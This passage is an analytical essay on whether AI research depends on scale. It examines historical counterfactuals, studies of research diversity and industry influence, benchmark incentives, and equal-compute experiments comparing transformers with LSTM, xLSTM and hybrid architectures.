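Modern methods alone cut the errors by about 60 percent, from 82 to 32, without enlarging the network. They nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have meant almost 12 days on the 1989 machine. More data cut the errors by about a third on its own and by a quarter when added to the modern methods.

Training on the larger dataset also took more compute. Karpathy's run with the 1989 methods made 100 passes over 50,000 images, about 30 times as much training as the original, which would have taken the old workstation three months. Extra passes over the original images helped little without other changes. Karpathy eventually ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would take a larger network and therefore a bigger computer.

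The rerun suggests that researchers in 1989 were some way short of the best results their machines allowed. But Karpathy already knew which ideas would work. Testing 100 ideas in sequence in 1989, at three days each, would have taken most of a year, and many useful ideas emerged only once faster machines made such trials quick. Karpathy also kept backpropagation throughout, so the experiment provides evidence about the reliance on scale but hardly any about whether another learning method could have done better.

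Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns the exercise into teaching notebooks in which students repeat it and try modern techniques. Cireşan's group had in effect done the opposite in 2010, running an old algorithm on new hardware, and concluded that better hardware may matter more than better algorithms. But their result also depended partly on newer methods, because they continually distorted the training images to imitate unsteady handwriting, and the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

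### More money for neural networks after 1969

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks. In a familiar counterfactual about the learning method, which has no clear originator, funders kept supporting neural networks anyway.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron, a network with a single layer, could not compute certain quantities unless it had connections to every input. Fishman and Hancox-Li explain that adding layers could also solve the problem, but that people dismissed training such networks as computationally intractable. *Ten Hard Problems* lists Minsky's opposition among the social factors that held back neural networks.

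More money might have led researchers to a workable training method sooner. Cireşan and colleagues trace multilayer networks to Paul Werbos in 1974, LeCun in 1985, and David Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986. So the key ideas appeared within five years of the book, while neural networks were out of favour. A larger community might have taken them up then and saved about a decade. Several people arrived at these ideas, which also suggests that the method did not depend on one lucky discovery.

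Slow computers would still have been a problem. Even if computers became only ten times faster each decade, the network that took three days to train in 1989 would have taken about three months on a comparable machine in 1974. Researchers could have developed the theory earlier, but they would have struggled to show that it was useful.

This scenario is also odd evidence for critics of today's methods to rely on, because it describes how AI might have reached neural networks sooner. At most, it shows that researchers were once stuck on other methods.

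### Research under a compute cap

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how many recent advances researchers could have made under a cap on compute. The answer would help show how much AI research relies on scale. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

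About half of the innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original transformer experiments used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that even strict controls on compute would not stop language models from improving, since some algorithmic advances work at small scale.

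A fixed cap on compute would become more restrictive over time. Barnett finds that, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the median compute behind an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so researchers used more compute than the estimates show. With less compute available, they would also have used it more sparingly, so the estimates don't establish the minimum they needed.

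The choice of innovations is a bigger limitation for the lock-in question. The list contains only ideas that developers of large transformers adopted. One of them, ZeRO, spreads the training of a large model across many chips, so researchers under a tight compute cap would have had little use for it. They might have developed quite different methods, as Barnett acknowledges, but a list of what developers adopted without a cap can't include those. The study therefore supports the view that many improvements to today's methods began with small experiments, but it doesn't show whether scarce compute would have led the field to different methods.

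### Equal investment in other methods

Fishman and Hancox-Li's proposal to invest as much time and energy in the alternatives as in neural networks bears most directly on the learning method. It is also the hardest scenario to assess, because it requires imagining different work by thousands of people over decades. Symbolic AI has been partly tested, since it dominated the field for years, but it did so without modern computers.

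Counterfactuals about architecture can be explored on a much smaller scale. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (Merity, 2019) imagines an "alternate history" in which the inventors of the transformer never published it. To see how far the older LSTM design could go, Merity improved one on a single GPU, using about a day of training. The models were tested on predicting Wikipedia text and scored in bits per character, where lower is better. The LSTM scored 1.330 without attention and 1.076 with a single, simplified attention mechanism. A slightly smaller transformer scored 1.06, and the best large one scored 0.99.

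The small gap suggests that language modelling could have kept improving for some time without the transformer. But attention provided most of the improvement, and Merity also borrowed a layer similar to one in the transformer, so the imagined history depends on ideas from the real one. The experiment also doesn't show how the two designs would have compared at frontier scale.

Merity could run this test because one person can recombine parts that already exist. A mature Bayesian or symbolic rival would need parts that haven't been invented yet, and each invention would affect what researchers tried next. Even if a forecast of that process had only ten steps, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 35 percent. Removing one invention from AI's history, or adding one earlier, therefore can't show how an untried research programme would have matured.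 Even for neural networks, someone who read in 2004 that a graphics card made one network run 20 times as fast could not have worked out from that how well such networks would perform in 2012.

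## Publication and citation records

Publication records can at least show which methods researchers have neglected, and when. They also show who writes AI research and whose papers the rest of the field cites.

### The record up to 2025

The most recent long-run data come from *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science. For each year, Bekkerman and colleagues drew 100,000 random pairs of papers per discipline and scored how much each pair's scientific terms differed, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. The average score fell almost linearly in computer science but barely changed in physics and mathematics. They attribute the fall to computer science converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

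The fall is small, roughly 0.016 over the decade, but two random papers share so few terms that the average always stays close to 1. The fall also slowed slightly after 2022, so ChatGPT did not start or speed up the convergence. Part of the fall may be unrelated to topics. Computer science papers have become more alike in layout, and the share that follow a standard seven-section order rose from 1 to 19 percent. In the health and life sciences, an apparent decline in diversity mostly disappeared once the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing. The series also covers all of computer science, so it would fall if database researchers moved into AI, even if AI itself had not narrowed.

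Topics within AI change quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts papers at major AI venues with "language model" among their keywords. There were fewer than 340 a year through 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, found growth in work on agents, safety and multimodal reasoning, while machine translation and graph-based methods levelled off. But the underlying methods can stay fixed through these changes, because a researcher who moves from machine translation to language-model agents can keep using the transformer, backpropagation and the GPU.

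The results also depend on which venues are counted. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which sorts AI papers into 150 topics, finds that journal articles focus more on older approaches such as fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conference papers focus more on robotics and deep learning. Counting only leading conferences would therefore make AI research look narrower than it is.

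### Three ways to measure diversity

Klinger and colleagues asked whether AI research was narrowing. They started with 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a repository where researchers share work before peer review. From these they selected the papers in four AI-related categories, plus papers from other categories that used the same technical terms unusually often. A topic model then grouped words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, such as "recurrent", "lstm" and "rnn", into topics and represented each paper as a mixture of them. The model produced 750 topics, and the researchers dropped 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret.

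They measured diversity in three ways, which are easiest to compare in an imaginary field with three topics: transformers, recurrent networks and symbolic logic. Transformers and recurrent networks often appear in the same papers, so suppose the distance between them is 0.2, while symbolic logic is 0.9 from both.

| Imaginary field | Transformers | Recurrent networks | Symbolic logic | Concentration | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
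|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.333 | 1.1 | 0.222 |
| No symbolic logic | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| No recurrent networks | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Mostly transformers | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.815 | 1.1 | 0.052 |

Balance depends only on each topic's share of the research. The concentration column measures it by adding up the squared shares, so a higher number means less diversity. The Weitzman measure joins the two closest topics, then joins the next closest to that pair, and adds up the distances. It depends on which topics exist and how far apart they are, but not on how many people work on them. The Rao-Stirling measure uses both shares and distances. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results.

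The field without symbolic logic and the field without recurrent networks are equally concentrated, but the second has kept a very different alternative to transformers, symbolic logic. The mostly transformer field has almost the same low Rao-Stirling score as the field without symbolic logic, yet its Weitzman score is as high as that of the evenly split field. If transformers stopped improving, a few people in the mostly transformer field would still know how to work on symbolic logic. The Weitzman measure is therefore more informative about whether a field could change direction, while the other two are more informative about where its effort goes now.

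### What Klinger and colleagues found

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly rose and levelled off earlier. So AI research became more varied in the first years of deep learning, as researchers tried the new techniques in many settings. The evidence of narrowing is a plateau with some signs of decline. The published charts put every series on a standardised scale, so they show when diversity changed but not by how much.

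Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a citation-based definition of AI papers, with a different topic model, and with a sample of 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. They ran each check 20 times with varying numbers of topics. The results generally showed the same pattern, except for some versions of the Weitzman measure.

It is less clear what the topics represent, because they mix methods with applications. A field that used one kind of network for medical scans, translation and driving would look diverse. The topics' shares are more direct evidence about methods. Computer vision and language grew, topics linked to symbolic techniques shrank, and statistical methods outside deep learning declined slightly.

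Klinger and colleagues also compared companies with other institutions. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, research involving companies was less diverse on every version of all three measures. The evidence from individual organisations is weaker. It comes from 18 regressions on 188 organisations, controlling for the year and the number of papers. Being a company was associated with lower diversity in 15 of them, but only five of the 18 estimates are more than twice their standard error. Half the regressions also include a separate baseline for each organisation. Because no organisation in the data changes its company status, these baselines should absorb any effect of that status, which makes the estimates hard to interpret. In the other nine regressions, only two estimates are clearly different from zero.

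MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. These universities were also among the companies' most frequent collaborators.

The result on influence is firmer. Papers involving a company received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest. After adjusting for year, number of institutions and topic, company papers still received about 2.1 times as many. Companies may be steering the field towards their own interests, but researchers may also cite company papers because they introduce better models or come with usable code, which companies seem more likely to release.

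The study acknowledges most of these limits. It calls its analysis descriptive, not causal, and accepts that some diversity may be dysfunctional, for instance when academics stick with old techniques because they lack the skills or equipment for new ones. It also notes that share-based measures can understate the range of ideas in a growing field. If AI grew from 10,000 papers a year to 50,000, a method whose share fell from 10 to 3 percent would still have grown from 1,000 papers to 1,500. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay about the study, adds that concentration "might simply be making research more efficient" by keeping people out of dead ends.

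### Industry's share of models, people and papers

Industry accounts for over 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index. A 2023 study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), found that companies had produced all ten of the largest models and that 70 percent of new AI PhDs went straight into industry. That share may have changed since. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford index, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia.

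University researchers still write most of the papers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied preprints in arXiv's main AI category, which numbered 12,520 in 2021 and 44,832 in 2025. Among papers whose affiliations they could identify, 38 percent had a company author in 2021 and 35 percent in 2025. They couldn't classify about a third of the papers, but they checked samples of these by hand. Applying the proportions from those samples to the unclassified papers puts the overall share with a company author at about 35 percent in 2021 and 36 percent in 2025.

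Longer data series show more growth in industry involvement. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 0.6 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998 and 9 percent in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds that 28 percent of language research papers from 2000 to 2024 had at least one industry author, but companies wrote fewer than 3 percent on their own. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds far more joint papers at leading conferences than around 2010, with some slowdown in 2022 and 2023.

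If companies have narrowed AI research since 2021, they therefore probably didn't do it by writing a larger share of the papers. They could have narrowed it through hiring, software, the models that others build on, or unequal access to compute.

It is also unclear whether company research is conservative. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which papers by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive. In citation research, this means roughly that later authors cite those papers instead of the work they built on. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, cite 2024 research suggesting that industry's work is less innovative than academia's. Their own explanation of the field's narrowing starts with a change in how the field measures success.

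### How benchmarks sped progress and narrowed the field

A benchmark is a shared test with a fixed dataset and a public score. Koch and Peterson trace its central role in AI to DARPA, the US military's research agency. Until the 1980s, DARPA gave large grants to a few leading groups and hardly checked the results. After symbolic AI disappointed its funders, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition in speech recognition. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly from unseen recordings would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

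In the first contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won clearly. Linguists had dismissed that approach as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled which approach was better. Benchmarks sped up research because anyone could see which method worked, copy it and try to improve on it, without agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

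The field was still broad in the 1990s and 2000s, when decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were all reasonably competitive. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods learn well from little data. Later papers mostly replaced the curves with tables of final accuracy. In such a table, a model that scores 91 percent after a month on 1,000 chips ranks above one that scores 90 percent after a day on a single chip.

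Using publication data from 1993 to 2018, Koch and Peterson find that neural network research began growing rapidly in 2013, while output on the other methods stayed roughly constant and so became a shrinking share of the field. They attribute this partly to career incentives. When publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan for researchers is to slightly improve the current best method. Large companies had further reasons to keep scaling, since they owned the necessary data and computers and could count on at least some improvement.

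Benchmarks have also helped new methods displace dominant ones, as in speech recognition and the 2012 ImageNet contest. They mainly disadvantage researchers whose methods score poorly for a long time before improving, as Bourlard complained in 1995.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a loop in which benchmarks and the models that do well on them reinforce each other. High scores attract money, software and researchers to a type of model, which then scores higher still. The paper summarises work by Dehghani and colleagues on how this happens. Rankings depend on which tasks a benchmark includes, and researchers feel pressure to use the benchmarks their community already uses. People building a new model can also learn from the mistakes earlier models made on the same test, which presumably helps most when the new model resembles the old ones. Where no standard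 test exists, researchers tend to pick one that suits their own model.

The choice of tasks alone can reverse how two methods rank on a benchmark. Suppose one method scores 80, 80 and 60 on three tasks and another scores 70, 70 and 90. The second has the higher average, 77 to 73. If the benchmark's designers had left out the third task, perhaps because no existing model did well on it, the first would have the higher average, 80 to 70.

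This loop probably does more to entrench the reliance on scale than the transformer does. Researchers can run the same tests on a recurrent language model as on a transformer, so they would quickly notice a better one. But a method that was slightly less accurate and needed a hundredth of the compute would get no credit for the savings in a table of accuracy scores. If users mostly care about accuracy, the tables reward the right thing, and the field's concentration on scale is closer to a preference than to lock-in. Some language researchers have called for scores that account for computing budgets and tuning, which would show the trade-off between accuracy and compute.

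### Would a stuck field look any different?

Since a field narrows in either case, counts of topics can't separate lock-in from preference, but other patterns in the same records might.

Funding changes offer one such test. A new grant scheme open to any method would allow a comparison between researchers who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar. If only the winners went back to topics they had abandoned, money or career pressure had probably been keeping them away from work they valued. If the winners carried on as before, preference would be the more likely explanation, although after ten years away they might have lost the skills to return. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

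If the preference explanation is right, researchers should leave a method after a rival has beaten it. The timing fits, since neural-network research took off the year after AlexNet's win. If researchers had abandoned support vector machines before anyone had produced a better result, the shift would have looked more like fashion.

Researchers could also track how quickly the field takes up ideas from outsiders. If researchers choose methods only by how well they work, a useful method should spread at about the same speed whoever invented it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* finds that Big Tech-funded papers are more insular in what they cite and favour recent work more strongly. We would expect this pattern in a closed community, but also in a field where a few laboratories recently produced most of the useful results. A better test would match pairs of methods with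 similar measured gains, one from a leading laboratory and one from elsewhere, and compare how long other groups took to adopt them.

Citations are a poor guide to whether a neglected topic deserves more work. Thousands of researchers might cite a paper on language models, far more than might cite an equally good paper on symbolic logic. Alternatives would therefore get few citations even if, as the crowding models suggest, one more researcher would achieve more on them than on the popular topic.

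Publication records have also become less informative about the leading laboratories because those laboratories now publish less. Koch and Peterson report that OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code after GPT-3 in 2020. According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code and made only four fully open-source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes.

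The missing papers could distort the record in either direction. Much of what these laboratories now withhold concerns large language models, so the published literature may look more varied than the work under way. But a company could also be testing a replacement for the transformer, or have tried and abandoned one, without publishing anything about it.

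## Experiments that compare methods at equal compute

Outsiders cannot see what the leading laboratories try in private, but they can train competing methods themselves. If a neglected method performs as well as the standard one with the same compute, something besides performance has to explain why the standard one is so much more popular. Nearly all the published comparisons concern architecture, testing transformers against recurrent networks or hybrid models.

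### What has to be equal

Researchers train a model with each of two methods, using the same text and the same amount of compute, then measure how well each model predicts text it has not seen. They repeat this at several compute budgets to see how quickly each method's error falls as compute increases, because a method that does worse at a small budget may do better at a larger one.

Researchers have to count each design's operations separately, because the usual rule of six operations per weight per token leaves out attention, the main difference between a transformer and a recurrent network. They also have to choose how to divide the compute between model size and the amount of training text. The best split differs between methods, so a fair test requires trying several splits for each method and comparing the best results.

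Tuning is the hardest part to equalise. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights, and a rate that suits one network can make another train badly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried eight learning rates on each design at 11 widths, estimated the best rate for each width, and used the trend to set the rate in their main runs. This treats the designs alike on one setting, but there are many others, and researchers have had years to learn which values suit transformers.

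### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which one method reduces the compute needed to match another. Suppose method A needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain error and method B needs 10^20. At that error, B has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 over A.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from using method B instead of method A as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that B trained with C/f(C) matches A trained with C. If f is always 3, one small experiment is enough to measure it. But f might be 3 at 10^20 FLOP and 30 at 10^23, in which case small experiments would greatly underestimate B's gain in large runs. B might even be worse than A in small runs (f below 1) and better in large ones (f above 1). A company that trains large models would then be wrong to reject B just because a university group had correctly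 rejected it for its own small runs.

The gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that a series of ever larger transformers of one fixed design would appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but would show no progress compared with a standard transformer.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out which algorithmic changes were responsible.

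The researchers began with a small transformer and swapped components for alternatives, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. For changes they did not test, the researchers took estimates from other papers: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token, 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these estimates, they could account for a total gain of about 76-fold at small scale.

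Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach a given error, measured above the minimum that no amount of compute removes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 percent of the transformer's remaining error but only 14 percent of the LSTM's, so the gap widens as compute grows. At the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the estimated gain is about 77-fold.

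The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Under influential advice from 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model about 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 paper known as Chinchilla found it better to increase both about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold gain from this change at 2023 compute budgets, although they note that nobody knows how many developers had followed the earlier advice.

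Extrapolated to 2023, all the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain, including a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to transformers. These gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

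These results suggest that the field had good reason to move away from the LSTM, and that the benefits went mainly to rich developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold at a budget of 10^16 FLOP, which is less than they would expect from ten years of hardware improvement.

### How far the LSTM result can be trusted

The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million weights and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in the slopes matter a great deal. When they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent and held the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

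The LSTM also had only one layer and none of the improvements researchers proposed later. One layer was reasonable at this scale, since two layers did worse in the same tests, but that may not hold for larger networks. The training setup may have handicapped the LSTM too. It followed an earlier recipe and sent error signals back through only 32 tokens of text, whereas the transformer could use all 128 tokens in each passage.

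The general finding is better supported than the exact numbers. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. The share of progress that depends on scale could be higher than 88 percent, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites estimates that the gain is 7- to 20-fold at larger budgets and grows with compute.

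### A recurrent network that keeps up

The xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM that can process a whole training text in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the transformer in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion weights and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. The xLSTM had lower error than the transformer at every compute budget tested.

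The reason seems to be that an xLSTM needs fewer operations to combine information across a text than a transformer's attention does, so the same compute can train a larger model. At a given size, the best xLSTMs and the best transformers predict text about equally well. The xLSTM's advantage grows with the length of the training texts, because attention needs more operations per token as texts get longer. When the trained models were run on a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, an xLSTM also began its answer in 30 to 50 percent less time than a transformer of the same size.

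The comparison may favour the xLSTM in some ways. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and some later transformers use more efficient forms of attention. Both designs used a training recipe that Beck and colleagues had adapted from an earlier xLSTM. Three of the five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, work at NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. However, the transformers closely reproduced a scaling trend that an independent group had measured, so the baseline was probably not badly trained.

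Beck and colleagues measured only prediction error, which can hide specific weaknesses. A recurrent network has a fixed-size memory, so it tends to struggle to copy or look up an exact detail from much earlier. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on this ability, but many practical tasks do.

The xLSTM also doesn't clearly improve faster than the transformer as compute grows. Among models trained on 22 tokens per weight, error scales as C^(−0.050) for transformers and C^(−0.047) for xLSTMs. If those rates held, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the transformer's error by about 2 percent relative to the xLSTM's. The difference is small and may be noise, but it gives no reason to expect the xLSTM's lead to grow at a fixed text length.

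Even so, the xLSTM scaled much better than the older LSTM, though both are recurrent networks. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM fell further behind with every increase in compute, while the xLSTM remained competitive up to budgets tens of thousands of times larger. The results from the older design therefore do not show that recurrent networks in general fail to scale.

### Mixing attention with recurrence

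Researchers have also tested how much attention a language model needs. In 2025 another group trained 72 models, half with 340 million weights and half with 1.3 billion, to compare six kinds of linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running memory, much as a recurrent network does, instead of comparing every token with every other. The group tested each kind alone and in hybrids with different proportions of ordinary attention layers.

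General language performance hardly depended on the proportion of linear to ordinary attention layers, but recall of details improved considerably as the researchers added ordinary attention layers. They recommend three to six linear layers for each ordinary one, which is enough to match a transformer's recall. They also found that the linear design that performed best alone was not necessarily the best in a hybrid, so testing a component by itself can be misleading about its value.

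*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer with six hybrids in which every other layer used a less compute-intensive substitute for attention. Three of the substitutes were recurrent, and the others limited attention to a window of preceding text. All seven designs had almost identical prediction error. The hybrids differed at first on long documents, but most of the difference disappeared with more training.

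Qiao and colleagues then tested which layers let the hybrids use long documents. When they restricted the remaining attention layers to about 2,000 tokens, error on long documents rose sharply. Restricting the substitute layers in the same way made little difference, even for recurrent layers that could in theory carry information indefinitely. The choice of substitute mainly affected how soon the attention layers learned to find distant information. Substitutes with a longer window slowed this learning, apparently because the model could usually predict the next word from the text within that window.

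These models were small, most with about 100 million weights or fewer. The researchers trained only the transformer and one hybrid at 480 million weights, so the curves for the other designs at that size are predictions.

The largest test comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the layers in the institute's existing transformer, Olmo 3, with a recurrent kind called Gated DeltaNet. The new model has 7 billion weights and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Olmo 3 was a stronger baseline than Llama 2 in one respect, since the replaced layers used limited attention windows rather than full attention.

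The hybrid matched Olmo 3's error on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 percent fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. The hybrid was a little worse at coding and general questions after the main training stage, but it led in every main category after a further stage. On a test of finding information in texts of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. The hybrid scored 85.0 with a different method.

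Merrill and colleagues changed some training settings between the two large models, so they also trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, under identical conditions. The hybrid again had lower error. But the rates at which the two designs improved with size and data were statistically indistinguishable, and the hybrid showed a clear advantage in data efficiency only when the researchers assumed that these rates were equal. At 10^22 FLOP, the projected error is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no difference.

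| Experiment | Designs compared | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformer and plain LSTM | 29 million weights | Transformer's lead grows with compute |
| Beck and colleagues | Transformer and xLSTM | 7 billion | xLSTM has lower error at every budget tested |
| 72-model comparison | Six kinds of linear attention, alone and in hybrids | 1.3 billion | Similar language performance, but recall needs some ordinary attention |
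| Qiao and colleagues | Transformer and six hybrids | 480 million | Almost identical error |
| Merrill and colleagues | Transformer and hybrid | 7 billion | Hybrid matches the transformer with 35 to 49 percent fewer tokens |

Merrill and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on whether the advantages of hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching. A 1.5- to 2-fold gain is worth having, but frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, which provides the same benefit in three to five months. A delay in adopting hybrids could therefore reflect ordinary caution. Hardware is not an obvious obstacle, because the hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 on the same equipment in early tests.

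### When equal tuning erased an advance

Metric learning, one of Fishman and Hancox-Li's examples, is a well-known case of unequal comparison. In the four years before 2020, papers claimed large improvements over methods that were about a decade old. Musgrave and colleagues then retrained the main methods with the same network and tuning procedure, and most of the improvement disappeared. Earlier papers had often paired the new method with a stronger network than the old method had used, so readers credited the method with gains that came from the network.

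In 2022 researchers trained a standard convolutional network with the training recipe developed for vision transformers, and this alone closed part of the gap between the two. They closed the rest by borrowing design choices from transformers. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks with about as much compute as very large vision transformers and obtained similar accuracy.

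The problem also affects training methods. Researchers long thought that transformers needed Adam (nearly the same as the AdamW that Karpathy used) and that plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for every weight, was inherently worse. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found very little difference with the right settings. In their own runs, the two methods improved with compute at about the same rate, but plain gradient descent was less stable and nearly impossible to use with large batches of training examples. Adam may therefore be popular partly because it is easier to tune, which is an advantage for anyone with limited time.

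In all of these cases, researchers had mistaken the effects of effort or resources for the merit of a method. They usually underrated the older method, because people proposing something new had little reason to spend months improving its competitor. A neglected alternative can be underrated for the same reason when it serves as the baseline in someone else's paper.

### What a close rival says about architecture

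If another design performs as well as the transformer, the field could presumably have standardised on it instead. The vision results support this quite strongly. Convolutional networks were already the standard in vision, and they could probably have stayed competitive with the same care as transformers received.

For language models, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that most of a transformer's attention layers seem to be replaceable and several different replacements work about equally well. Using some attention looks less arbitrary, because in both the 72-model comparison and Qiao and colleagues' experiments, the attention layers did something that the layers that use less compute did not do as well. The xLSTM is the main evidence that a model can work without any attention, but Beck and colleagues did not test it on tasks that depend on exact recall.

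A close rival in 2025 is also weak evidence about the choice researchers faced in 2017. The xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet did not exist then, and they use much of what the field learned from transformers. The xLSTM, for example, alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of processing layer that a transformer uses. The alternative in 2017 was the older LSTM, which scaled worse than the transformer.

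Four of the main refinements made to the transformer in later years cannot explain its lead over the old LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without them, and it improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one. Its exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. This is partial evidence against the lock-in explanation, on which the transformer wins only because it has received so much more attention since. The retro version still benefited from other things researchers have learned since 2017, such as how to initialise a transformer and how much text to train it on.

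Researchers therefore seem to have moved to transformers originally out of preference, but the continued dominance of transformers increasingly looks like one of several workable outcomes. If the alternatives are about as good, this is what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence, which is harmless. Lock-in would be harmful only if a rival were much better, and in these tests the largest advantage of any rival over the modern transformer is a factor of about 2.

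### Why the tests say little about the reliance on scale

Every competitive design in these experiments improves with more compute at about the same rate as the transformer. A hybrid that matched GPT-6 Astra with half of Astra's estimated training compute would still need about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 2,000 times as much as Olmo Hybrid used. Frontier research would therefore still be compute-intensive if any of these designs replaced the transformer.

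The choice of methods also limits what these tests can show. Researchers tend to run scaling studies on methods they expect to scale. All the designs here learn by gradient descent, predict the next token and run on GPUs. A method that became useful with very little compute and then stopped improving would look poor on a scaling graph, even if it were the best choice for many purposes.

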